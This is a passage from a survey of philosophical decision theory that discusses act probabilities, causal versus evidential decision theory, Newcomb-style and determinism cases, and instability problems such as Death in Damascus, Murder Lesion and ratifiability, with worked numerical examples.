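So while she is deciding, she can't have an overall credence in rain on her walk either. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, finds such consequences hard to accept. On this view, while he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether his wife will worry if he believes that she will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq.

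Spohn's first argument is that act probabilities play no role in a decision, because the agent chooses the act she likes best, however likely she was to choose it. Defenders of act probabilities agree that this is right in one sense. A reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) accepts that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy. But that fallacy arises only if an act's probability affects its own score, and it doesn't when outcomes are weighted by their probability given the act. The student's chance of passing if she studies can be 0.9 whether she thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to study. And she may have a credence about whether she will study even if her decision doesn't need it. Hájek, borrowing a comparison from Edward Elliott, points out that people care which state obtains, although Savage's theory makes no use of how much they care.

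The second argument concerns bets. If the odds people accept reveal their credences, then what she would pay for a ticket worth $10 if she studies should reveal her credence that she will study. But if she already prefers studying, she would buy the ticket at any price below $10, then study and collect. If she prefers not to study, she will buy only if the profit is large enough to change her mind. In both cases the price she accepts reflects what she wants to do, not how confident she is that she will study.

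Levi (2007) takes this further in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. If her fair price for the $10 ticket is $10, and credences are fair betting rates, then she must be certain that she will study. Levi holds that an act counts as an option only if the agent thinks she might perform it. Not studying would then not be an option. The same reasoning would eliminate every option except the best ones, so a principle of rational choice would never have anything to rule out.

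Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that someone who doubts she would go through with the act may refuse to pay so much for the bet. Levi answers that "buy the ticket and study" is itself one of her options, and that treating something as an option means being sure she will do it if she chooses it.

Joyce and Hájek reject the link between credences and bets for bets on one's own acts. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and be much less confident, so the bet would change the credence it was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a bet on one's own act to a thermometer that warms or cools the liquid it is in. The liquid still has a temperature, and the betting argument likewise shows only that bets are the wrong way to measure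 these credences. Levi partly concedes this. He allows that an agent could have credences about her options if they played no part in setting her betting rates, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

People seem to have credences about their own choices while they deliberate. In Hájek's example, someone choosing what to drink with dinner can think she is more likely to choose red wine than a shot of petrol. Someone still deciding between two job offers may think she is more likely to take one after the dean adds $10,000 to the salary. Hájek also thinks that Levi overlooks the effort of working out what to do. An agent can be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and until she knows, all her options remain open.

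Joyce argues that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her acts to the evidence she had beforehand about what she would do, because her decision is new evidence. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that this new evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision and a counterexample to evidential decision theory. Defending act probabilities therefore does not commit one to Jeffrey's rule.

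Jeffrey's rule can also work without act probabilities. Hájek prefers to take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, and Spohn and Levi both accept probabilities of outcomes given acts. The student can then say that her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies without saying how likely she is to study. This also fills a gap in Jeffrey's theory. If she becomes certain that she won't study, P(study) is 0 and the usual definition gives no value for P(pass | study), even though she could still choose to study.

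Levi thinks this change would remove the conflict over Newcomb's problem. He measures the predictor's reliability for each forecast, not for each choice. To convert one into the other, the agent needs to know how likely each forecast is, and combining those probabilities with the predictor's reliability would tell her how likely she is to take one box. If she can't have that credence, she can't do the calculation that favours one box. But if we state the reliability for each choice, as in the original calculation, she already has the conditional probabilities she needs, and taking one box still has the higher expected value under Jeffrey's formula.

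## Counting only what the act would bring about

Causal decision theorists agree with Jeffrey that the probabilities in the formula can differ from one act to another, but they reject P(s | a) because it also changes when the act is only a sign of the state. Each version of CDT replaces P(s | a) with a probability that should change only if the act would affect the state.

### Credences about what would happen

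The earliest version is in Stalnaker's letter to Lewis. It weights each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(a □→ s) u(a, s)

As before, a □→ s means "if she did a, s would obtain". Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal, arguing that anyone weighing a major decision should consider, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. They called the result *utility* and the quantity given by Jeffrey's formula *value*.

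The new formula still ranks studying above not studying for the student. In Newcomb's problem, "if she took one box, the million would be there" and "if she took both, the million would be there" have the same probability, so the formula ranks taking both boxes above taking one.

These results depend on reading the conditionals in the right way. In *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, Gallow (2022) describes someone telling you that if you jumped, you would die. You answer that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a safety net. Both remarks sound true, but they can't both be true on a single reading. The usual explanation is that the other speaker holds fixed the absence of a net, while you hold fixed your wish to live. Someone who used your reading to decide whether to jump would conclude that jumping is safe. The decision formula must therefore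 use the reading that holds present circumstances fixed.

Chance creates another difficulty. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Taking it would lose either $99 or $100. But suppose nothing settles how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "if I took it, I would lose $99" is false, and so is "if I took it, I would lose $100". Both have a probability of zero, so the bet scores 0, the same as declining it, and the formula permits the agent to take it.

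Some philosophers would insist that the coin would land either heads or tails, even if it is indeterminate which. The formula still fails, because it requires one of the two conditionals to be true by itself.

### Factors she can and can't influence

Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by leaving counterfactuals out of the formula. He divided the facts relevant to a decision into those the agent's act may influence and those it may not. Let k be a full specification of the factors outside her influence, and c a specification of factors within it. In the notation used here, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his rule as

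EU(a) = Σₖ P(k) Σ_c P(c | k and a) u(c and k and a)

The inner sum is the act's expected utility if k is true. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighting each by the agent's credence in that k. In the coin example, k includes the fact that the coin is fair, so heads has a probability of one half given k and the bet. The bet scores −99.5, so she should decline it.

Jeffrey's formula can use the same two partitions. In Armendt's comparison, the only difference is that Jeffrey would weight each k by P(k | a), where Skyrms uses P(k). The two rules therefore agree whenever the act is no evidence about the factors outside the agent's influence. Suppose someone tosses a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, and she thinks each bias equally likely. Because tossing the coin is no evidence about which way it is biased, she can use a probability of one half for heads.

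Skyrms's rule does most work when an act has a real effect and is also a symptom of something else. Suppose the smoker now thinks that the gene causes most of the extra cancer among smokers, but that smoking does a little harm too. Her credences about cancer are:

| | Has the gene | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer if she smokes | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cancer if she doesn't | 0.80 | 0.10 |

She thinks she is as likely to smoke as not. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't, so it is 0.5 overall. As before, smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10.

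If she has the gene, smoking scores 0.85 × (−9) + 0.15 × 1 = −7.5, and not smoking scores −8. If she doesn't have it, the scores are −0.5 and −1. Skyrms's rule averages these using a credence of 0.5 for both acts:

EU(smoke) = 0.5 × (−7.5) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −4

EU(don't smoke) = 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−1) = −4.5

EDT uses a different credence in the gene for each act:

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−7.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −6.1

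V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4

CDT recommends smoking and EDT recommends abstaining. The agent's credence in cancer is 0.71 given that she smokes and 0.24 given that she doesn't, a gap of 47 percentage points. Smoking itself accounts for 5 of those points, and the other 42 come from the evidence her choice gives about her genes. Under Skyrms's rule, only the 5 points due to smoking itself count against it.

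Skyrms's rule can also favour abstaining. If smoking raised her risk by 20 points with or without the gene, smoking would score −5.5, and she should abstain.

Other theorists reach the same numbers with causal diagrams. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes an "interventionist" version of CDT, which weights outcomes by P(s | do(a)), the probability of state s if something makes act a happen and cuts it off from its usual causes. If an outside force settled whether the woman smoked, her smoking would no longer be a sign of the gene. P(cancer | do(smoke)) is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5, and P(cancer | do(not smoke)) is 0.45. These probabilities again give −4 for smoking and −4.5 for not smoking.

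### Dependency hypotheses

Skyrms's rule leaves the agent to work out which factors belong in k. Lewis gave a more direct description of what she needs. A *dependency hypothesis* is a maximally specific proposition about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. Lewis's rule is

EU(a) = Σₖ P(k) u(a and k)

where each k is now a dependency hypothesis, and u(a and k) is an average in Jeffrey's sense if a and k leave anything open. For the smoker, one hypothesis is that her chance of cancer would be 0.85 if she smoked and 0.80 if she didn't. The other has chances of 0.15 and 0.10. She can't influence which is true, because each already says what her influence would be.

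Lewis, like Skyrms, thought that there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed, but he assumed that there is always a fact about what its chance of landing heads would have been. If there is also a fact about which outcome each act would lead to, a dependency hypothesis becomes a list of those outcomes, much like a canonical state, and Lewis's rule agrees with Gibbard and Harper's. Gallow also shows that Lewis's rule agrees with Skyrms's when each k, together with an act, fixes the chances, the agent's credences follow those chances, and one of the two partitions is a finer division of the other.

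Lewis's formula looks so much like Savage's that one might try it with any convenient set of states. But with the wrong states it gives the wrong answer. The table shows what the smoker gets from Σₛ P(s) u(a and s) under three partitions:

| States | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, no gene | −4 | −4.5 |
| Cancer, no cancer | −3.75 | −4.75 |
| Rain in Paris tomorrow, no rain | −6.1 | −2.4 |

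Whether she gets cancer depends partly on whether she smokes. Using her overall credence in cancer, 0.475, for both acts leaves out the harm smoking does, so smoking comes out ahead by the full value of the pleasure, and would do so even if it raised her risk by 20 percentage points or more. The student made the same mistake with "pass" and "fail".

Using the weather in Paris as the states gives the same result as using no states, even though smoking has no effect on the weather. Given that it rains in Paris and she smokes, she is still 80% confident that she has the gene, so u(smoke and rain) is −6.1, the score EDT gives to smoking. The states must therefore be causally independent of her act and also specific enough that, within each one, her act is no longer a sign of anything else that matters. A dependency hypothesis is specific enough because it settles all the relevant causal facts.

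Savage's formula gives the same scores as Lewis's if two conditions hold. Every dependency hypothesis must fall within a single Savage state, and the utility of an act in that state must be the same under every hypothesis that falls within it. We can then group the hypotheses by state:

Σₖ P(k) u(a and k) = Σₛ [Σ_{k in s} P(k)] u(a, s) = Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

The umbrella's owner meets both conditions. There may be thousands of hypotheses about how the day could go, but under each one it will either rain whatever she carries or stay dry whatever she carries. If a given choice would leave her just as wet under every "rain" hypothesis, her two columns are enough. The student's "pass" column fails because, under some dependency hypotheses, she passes only if she studies.

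### Moving probability to the nearest worlds

Howard Sobel and Joyce removed the need to choose a special partition. They also dropped Lewis's assumption that there is always a fact about what the chances would have been. Their method is called *imaging*, and the easiest way to understand it is to compare it with conditioning in Newcomb's problem. If the agent is evenly undecided and the predictor is 95% accurate, her credences are:

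| | Million there | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| She takes both | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Conditioning on taking one box deletes the bottom row and doubles the top one, which gives a probability of 0.95 that the million is there. Imaging on taking one box instead moves the probability of each possibility in the bottom row to the nearest possibility in which she takes one box. The contents of the box are the same there, so the 0.025 for taking both with the million there and the 0.475 in the bottom right cell each move to the cell directly above. The probability of the million stays at 0.5, so taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000.

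In general, let v_a(w) be the share of world v's probability that imaging on a sends to world w. A world in which the agent already does a normally keeps all of its own. Then

P_a(w) = Σᵥ P(v) v_a(w)

EU(a) = Σ_w P_a(w) u(w)

Imaging can divide a world's probability among several other worlds. Suppose that in one world an agent turns down a bet on a fair coin. Imaging on her taking the bet moves that world's probability to two worlds where she takes it, half to one where the coin lands heads and half to one where it lands tails.

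The formula sums over whole worlds, so it doesn't matter how the smoker groups them. For any partition, even one based on the weather in Paris, EU(a) is the sum of P_a(s) times the average utility of the worlds in s, as long as that average is also weighted by P_a. The proof is the same as for Jeffrey's formula, with P_a in place of probability given a. The smoker can therefore go back to "cancer" and "no cancer" and calculate the expected utility of smoking as 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.

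Joyce thought that imaging should usually match the agent's expectation of what the chances would be, but he allowed for cases in which nothing settles those chances. Suppose she is 90% confident that a coin would have a 0.5 chance of landing heads if she tossed it, and 10% confident that nothing settles that chance. Joyce's condition then requires only that P_toss(heads) lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

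This flexibility makes the theory depend on a judgement about which worlds are nearest, and the smoker has to make that judgement correctly. If she thought the nearest world in which she abstains was one where she lacks the gene, imaging would recommend abstaining. An agent who doesn't already know what her acts can influence can't work it out from the formula.

Both Skyrms's version and Joyce's have representation theorems. Armendt adapted results from Peter Fishburn to show that preferences satisfying certain axioms determine a single probability function for Skyrms's rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joyce's more general theorem yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probability of an outcome on the supposition of an act.

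### Causes or counterfactuals?

An agent should not always choose the act with the best effects, even though the name "causal decision theory" suggests this. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a counterexample based on an example of Christopher Hitchcock's. You and Mary each have a button. If anyone presses a button today, a government department will improve the world tomorrow. The department ignores every signal after the first. You have until 8 p.m. to press your button, and you are certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards.

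If you press your button, you will cause the improvement. But it will happen anyway, and you don't care who causes it, so you have no reason to press, and it would be foolish to pay a dollar to do so. An agent who added up the good effects of her acts would pay the dollar, but one who followed any of the formulas above would not.

An agent can also care about features of an act that aren't effects of it. Schwarz's blog post *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* considers a man who wants to speak the truth for its own sake. His speaking doesn't cause his words to be true, so a theory that counted only the causal consequences of speaking would make this desire irrelevant to what he should say.

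In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that causal and counterfactual decision theory are different theories, and that the counterfactual one is better. He uses cases where what an act would cause differs from what would be true if the agent performed it. Gallow replies that causal decision theorists held the counterfactual theory all along. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper stated their formula in terms of counterfactuals. Lewis identified his dependency hypotheses with sets of counterfactuals about chances, though with some misgivings, and Joyce called decision making "an essentially subjunctive endeavor". Even Skyrms, who found ordinary counterfactuals too ambiguous to base a theory on, accepted a version of his theory that used them, provided that they held fixed everything outside the agent's influence.

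If Gallow is right about this history, the button case refutes a slogan that doesn't describe the theory very well, and the disagreement with Hedden is mostly about the name. But defining the theory by counterfactuals makes it depend on particular views about what would have been different if someone had acted otherwise, and those views cause trouble when the laws of nature are deterministic.

### Betting on the past and the laws

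Laws are deterministic if they and the complete state of the world at one time settle everything that happens at every other time. Suppose an agent is certain that our laws are deterministic, and can either raise her arm or keep it down. Arif Ahmed asks her to bet on whether yesterday's state of the world and the actual laws together settle that she will keep it down. Kment gives the payoffs:

| | They settle that she keeps it down | They don't |
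|---|---|---|
| Raise it | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

She has no influence over the past or the laws, so the columns are causally independent of her choice. Raising her arm is better by $9 in each column, so CDT implies that she should raise it. But if she raises it, then the past and the laws didn't settle that she would keep it down, so she is certain to lose a dollar, whereas she is certain to win a dollar if she keeps it down. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down, as EDT implies.

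The $10 and −$10 cells are stranger than the unlikely cells in Newcomb's problem. Even a superb predictor could have made a mistake, so there is a possible world in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million. But if our past and our laws settle that she won't raise her arm, there is no possible world with that past and those laws in which she does. CDT recommends raising her arm partly because of a $10 prize she could never collect.

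Ahmed's other example concerns a set of deterministic laws, L, that the agent is highly confident are the true ones. She can assert L or deny it, and cares only about saying something true. Surely she should assert it, but Gibbard and Harper's formula scores denying L at least as high, however confident of L she is. This is because, on the usual account of counterfactuals, the past would have been the same if she had acted differently. Suppose that L would be true if she asserted it. Given L, yesterday's state of the world then leads to her asserting it. If she denied L with the same past behind her, L would have to be false, and her denial would be true. So denying L would be speaking the truth whenever asserting it would be.

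One could instead say that if she had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different all the way back. This gives the right answer in both of Ahmed's cases. But Kment constructs a mirror image of the arm-raising bet, in which the relevant proposition concerns the actual past under whatever laws hold. In that case, the revised account recommends raising the arm.

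Adam Elga's *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) proves that no account of what to suppose about an act can avoid all such trouble. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* presents the proof using two bets. The agent is very confident of a deterministic theory, D. In the first bet, raising her hand wins $100 if D is true, and keeping it down wins $100 if D is false. In the second, she gets a million dollars if H is true, whatever she does, and an extra $1,000 for keeping her hand down. H is the claim that the world began in one of the conditions from which D implies that she raises her hand.

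It seems that she should raise her hand in the first bet, because D is probably true. The other bet is a version of Newcomb's problem, with H in the role of the prediction, so a causal decision theorist will want her to keep her hand down. But the two answers conflict. Write P_up and P_down for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and on the supposition that she doesn't. A compact version of Elga's argument is

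P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D) > P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H)

If we suppose that her hand goes up, D can be true only if H is, which gives the left inequality. The middle inequality must hold if raising her hand is the better bet on D. If we suppose that her hand stays down, H can be true only if D is false, which gives the right inequality. So P_up(H) is greater than P_down(H), as if raising her hand could affect how the world began. If her credence in D is 0.9 under both suppositions, the gap is at least 0.8, and raising her hand in the Newcomb bet scores at least 799,000 more than keeping it down.

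Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it shows a fault in CDT. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same credences in both bets. Fusco points out that learning the prizes can change how likely the agent thinks she is to raise her hand, and so change her credence in H. The agent may therefore start each bet with the same credences but act on different ones. If she faces both bets at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down dominates only if its $1,000 bonus exceeds the prize for betting correctly on D. With a larger prize, the combined bet isn't a Newcomb problem, and CDT isn't committed to either answer.

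This shows that an agent could reach both of the choices Elga wants, but there is a drawback. If keeping her hand down is better in the Newcomb bet however small the bonus, then her credences when she acts must be such that P_up(H) doesn't exceed P_down(H). It follows from the other two inequalities that P_up(D) can't exceed P_down(not D). So if she is 90% confident of D on the supposition that she keeps her hand down, she can be at most 10% confident of D on the supposition that she raises it. She would have to think that if she raised her hand, her favourite theory of physics would probably be false.

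Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the counterfactual approach but argue that not every counterfactual is relevant to a decision. Kment makes a larger change. He thinks an agent should hold fixed whatever facts her decision doesn't affect, including the laws, and should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. In Ahmed's bet, the agent is certain that the past and the laws settle what she does. If she assumes that raising her arm is compatible with them, then they don't settle that she keeps it down, so raising it is worth −$1, compared with $1 for keeping it down.

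Kment's agent evaluates her acts by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. Her overall evaluation is a weighted average of the two. This handles Ahmed's cases well, but it means giving up the general rule that a dominant act is best if the states are causally independent of it. In Newcomb's problem, someone sure that the past and the laws determine her choice should apparently take one box. Even a modest suspicion of determinism may be enough to make taking one box better, because EDT favours one box by 899,000 while CDT favours both by only 1,000. Many causal decision theorists will find this harder to accept than losing a dollar in Ahmed's cases.

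Andrew Bacon also offers a positive argument for CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he showed in 2022 that only CDT maximises the expectation of an act's *actual value*, which is roughly the value of what the act would in fact lead to. Bacon takes this to be the basic quantity that should guide action. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always has the higher actual value.

But Kment's agent also tries to maximise a quantity that depends on the facts rather than her evidence, which is the value of the outcome she would get with every unaffected fact held fixed. This quantity differs from actual value in Ahmed's bet. Suppose she keeps her arm down and wins $1. If actual value follows the usual account of counterfactuals, raising her arm would have been worth $10, because the past would have been the same and the laws would have been different. On Kment's account, no possible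 world contains both that act and all the facts she couldn't affect, so she didn't miss a chance to win $10.

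## Choices that are evidence about their own effects

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates, so causal decision theory (CDT) ranks it first whatever the agent expects to do. When no act dominates, the ranking depends on her credences about the states, which can change as she leans toward one act. If an act is evidence for a state, then becoming more confident that she will choose the act makes her more confident of the state, and this changes the act's expected utility.

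### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's standard example uses an old story about meeting Death in a market. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already lists the city where he will look for her, either Damascus or Aleppo, based on a forecast of where she will be. She dies if they are in the same city and survives otherwise. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and travelling to Aleppo subtracts 1.

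| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the forecast is 90% accurate whichever city she chooses, and let x be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. CDT uses this figure in both rows:

EU(stay) = 10(0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x

EU(go) = 9(0.9 − 0.8x) − (0.1 + 0.8x) = 8 − 8x

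If she is sure she will stay, staying scores 1 and going scores 8, so she should go. If she is sure she will go, going scores 0 and staying scores 9, so she should stay. If x is her probability of going, the two options score equally, at 4.5 each, when 16x = 7, or x = 7/16. Below 7/16, going looks better, so she has a reason to lean further towards Aleppo. Above it, staying looks better and she leans back.

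At no point does she think that her choice could alter the appointment book. The states are causally independent of her act throughout, and only her evidence about them changes. (The calculation does require her to have a credence about her own act, which Spohn and Levi reject.)

EDT avoids this difficulty because its scores for staying and going don't depend on x. If she stays, she has a 10% chance of surviving, so staying is worth 1. If she goes, she has the same chance but also pays for the journey, so going is worth 0. Under EDT, she should therefore stay.

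The instability also depends on how accurate Death's forecasts are. If his accuracy is p for both cities, someone who is sure she will stay assigns staying a value of 10(1 − p) and going a value of 10p − 1. Going is better only if p is above 0.55. If p is lower than that, she can decide to stay and still prefer staying.

### Decisions that frustrate or reinforce themselves

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) examine theories on which what a person subjectively ought to do, that is, what she should do in light of her beliefs, can depend on what she believes she will do. They call this *Decision Dependence*. Death in Damascus is self-frustrating because a person's confidence that she will perform either act counts against performing it.

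*Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) gives an example in which a "nice demon" produces the opposite effect. The demon forecasts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges to reward her if the forecast is right. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain the forecast is right and starts out 90% confident that she will choose the first act, so CDT scores the first act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. Leaning towards the first act makes it look better still, so she chooses it and gets a reward of 1.

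If she had started more than one-third confident of choosing the second act, the same process would have led her to a reward of 2. CDT would approve of either choice once she had made it. EDT recommends the second act from the start. The agent who ends up with 1 can say that by the time she chose, the second act would have given her nothing, but it is hard to see why her initial guess about herself should have determined which act she chose.

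### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that cases like these refute CDT, though he accepted its advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his best-known case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. She would like to kill him, but missing would be worse than not shooting. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009), the agent knows that 30% of people like her have the lesion. Of those with it, 70% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and never miss.

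| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −10 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If her credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, CDT scores shooting at 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 and refraining at 0. But shooting is strong evidence that she has the lesion. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28, so her credence in the lesion is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75 given that she shoots, but only 0.125 given that she refrains. EDT therefore scores shooting at −5 and recommends refraining.

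Egan agreed that she should refrain. He took CDT to mean that an agent should hold fixed her initial views about what her acts would cause, even when she knows that choosing an act will change those views. Someone who follows that advice here shoots even though she expects to miss by the time she pulls the trigger.

*Smokers and psychos* defends CDT by arguing that if it is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. The cases do have a lot in common, since whether the agent has the lesion is already settled, like the contents of the opaque box, and shooting is only a sign of the lesion. But two-boxers can point out that someone about to take both boxes still thinks that taking both is better, whereas someone about to shoot no longer thinks that shooting is better.

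### Acts that still look best once chosen

Jeffrey made this difference into a test in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He had come to think that evidential expected utility gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem, and he wanted to correct it without abandoning his framework. An act is *ratifiable* if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has chosen it. Skyrms makes this precise using states k that she can't influence:

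U(b | a) = Σₖ P(k | a) u(b and k)

U(b | a) is the causal score of act b, supposing the agent has chosen act a. Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every available act b.

In Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor, suppose an agent has chosen one box. Given that choice, the expected value of taking one box is 950,000 and that of taking both is 951,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If she has chosen both, the expected value of taking both is 51,000 and that of taking one is 50,000, so taking both is the only ratifiable act.

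The woman in Damascus has no ratifiable act:

| | She has chosen to stay | She has chosen to go |
|---|---|---|
| Score of staying | 1 | 9 |
| Score of going | 8 | 0 |

The test compares the two scores in each column, and in both columns the act she hasn't chosen scores higher. EDT instead compares the score for staying in the left column with the score for going in the right column. Murder Lesion has the same problem. Refraining scores 0 in both cases, while shooting scores −5 if she has chosen to shoot and 7.5 if she has chosen to refrain.

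A strict rule against unratifiable acts would thus forbid everything the agent can do. Joyce discusses a weaker version. If the agent has an option she wouldn't regret choosing, it forbids the ones she would. This rule forbids nothing in either case, so it doesn't help her. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest current expected utility, even if she expects to regret it. In Murder Lesion, that act is shooting.

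A single ratifiable act can also be a poor choice. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, use an earlier example from Skyrms in which the agent picks one of three shells. A reliable predictor has put money under them according to its forecast:

| | Forecast: J | Forecast: K | Forecast: L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Shell L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

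Only J is ratifiable. Someone who chooses K will wish she had chosen L, and vice versa. A rule of always choosing ratifiable acts over unratifiable ones therefore requires her to take J for a dollar, even if she is almost certain that the money is under the other two shells. Avoiding J seems worth the regret of getting $9 instead of $10.

Skyrms also argues that to apply the test, the agent must already have identified the states her acts can't influence. Once she has identified them, she could put them straight into Savage's formula, so Jeffrey's theory still needs causal judgements even with ratifiability.

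### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Perhaps the agent should let her credences change as she deliberates and see where they end up. Skyrms had proposed a model of this in 1982, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* notes that his example then, a "mean demon", has the same form as Death in Damascus. In the model, she becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, and then recalculates. For the woman in Damascus, the rate at which x changes is proportional to

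EU(go) − EU(stay) = 7 − 16x

This is positive below 7/16 and negative above it, so x approaches 7/16 from any starting point.

In Joyce's version, the agent revises her credences in steps. Each time, she multiplies her credence in each act by that act's expected utility, divided by the average expected utility of all her acts, weighted by her credences. If her credence in going starts at 0.2, going has an expected utility of 6.4 and staying has one of 2.6, so the average is 3.36. Her new credence in going is 0.2 × 6.4/3.36, or about 0.38. The next two steps take it to 0.43 and 0.44. The adjustment must be gradual, because an agent who became certain at every step that she would choose the better act would switch between Damascus and Aleppo forever.

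Deliberation can also lead away from a ratifiable act. Suppose the predictor in the shell example never errs and the agent thinks she is equally likely to choose K or L. If her credence in choosing J is j, then J scores j, while K and L each score 9.5(1 − j). Deliberation leads her to J only if she starts more than about 90% confident of choosing it. Otherwise she ends up undecided between K and L, which seems a better result than the one Jeffrey's test gives.

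In Skyrms's model, the woman in Damascus has no reason to prefer either city once she reaches 7/16, but she still has to choose one. Schwarz considers whether decision theory should recommend a state of decision or indecision in such cases, instead of an act. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, he also points out that some problems have neither a ratifiable act nor a stable state of indecision, and he isn't sure what to recommend there.

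Frank Arntzenius favours a *mixed act*, in which a chance device sends her to Aleppo with probability 7/16. If Death can't foresee the device's result and forecasts "Aleppo" with probability 0.45, she survives about 49% of the time. After subtracting the cost of travel, the mixed act is worth 4.5, the same as each of the two acts at equilibrium.

Without such a device, 4.5 looks far too high. If Death is still 90% accurate about people who reach equilibrium and then just pick a city, she has a 10% chance of surviving. She also has a 7/16 chance of making the journey, which lowers her utility by 1, so she can expect about 0.56. An evidential decision theorist who stays in Damascus can expect 1. CDT reaches 4.5 because it evaluates each act using the credences she has before she learns which act she picks.

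It is unclear whether Death could remain so accurate. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) questions whether anyone could simulate unstable deliberation almost perfectly, since the process might greatly magnify tiny errors in the simulation. A forecast that is right nine times in ten doesn't require near-perfect simulation, but something in the agent's mind must still settle which city she picks when her reasons are evenly balanced.

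Joyce explains that mixed acts don't help in Murder Lesion. Without further assumptions, deciding to toss a coin is not evidence about the lesion, so the agent's credence that she has it stays at 0.3. Shooting therefore still scores 4, while a fair coin toss between shooting and refraining scores only 2. There may also be a penalty for randomising, or she may be able to ignore the result of the toss.

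### Acting only on all the evidence

Joyce thinks Egan was wrong both about what CDT recommends and about what the agent should do. CDT requires her to *evaluate* her acts using her current credences. But she should *act* on that evaluation only once her credences take account of all her available evidence about what her acts would cause, and allow her to be confident that she will choose an act with the highest expected utility.

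At the start of Murder Lesion, neither holds. Shooting scores 4, so if she is rational she should expect to shoot, yet she is only 28% confident that she will. Shooting looks better to her, which is evidence that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion, but she hasn't yet used this evidence. Once she does, shooting looks worse, and she is ready to act only when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.5 and both acts score 0.

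Joyce describes two ways to reach equilibrium. In *free* updating, the agent keeps her credence that she has the lesion at 0.75 if she shoots and 0.125 if she doesn't, and changes only her credence that she will shoot. At equilibrium this is 0.6, which makes her credence in the lesion 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. She must then think that, whether or not she has the lesion, she is more likely to shoot than other people in the same condition.

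In *constrained* updating, she keeps her credence that she will shoot at 0.7 given that she has the lesion and 0.1 given that she doesn't. Her overall credence that she will shoot is then 0.4 at equilibrium, and it can't exceed 0.7, however strongly she feels inclined to shoot. Joyce links free updating to the view that her choice isn't bound by the lesion's usual effects, and constrained updating to the view that her choice is partly an effect of the lesion. He prefers constrained updating but has no general argument against free updating.

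Whichever method she uses, Joyce permits her to shoot or to refrain. The equilibrium credences of 0.4 and 0.6 measure how strongly she is motivated to shoot, and she doesn't have to randomize her choice to match them. Similarly, the woman in Damascus may go to either city once her credence has reached 7/16. This answers Egan's charge that CDT requires shooting, but Egan holds that shooting is irrational, and someone who shares his intuition will find permission to shoot almost as bad as a requirement.

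### Deliberation that removes the correlation
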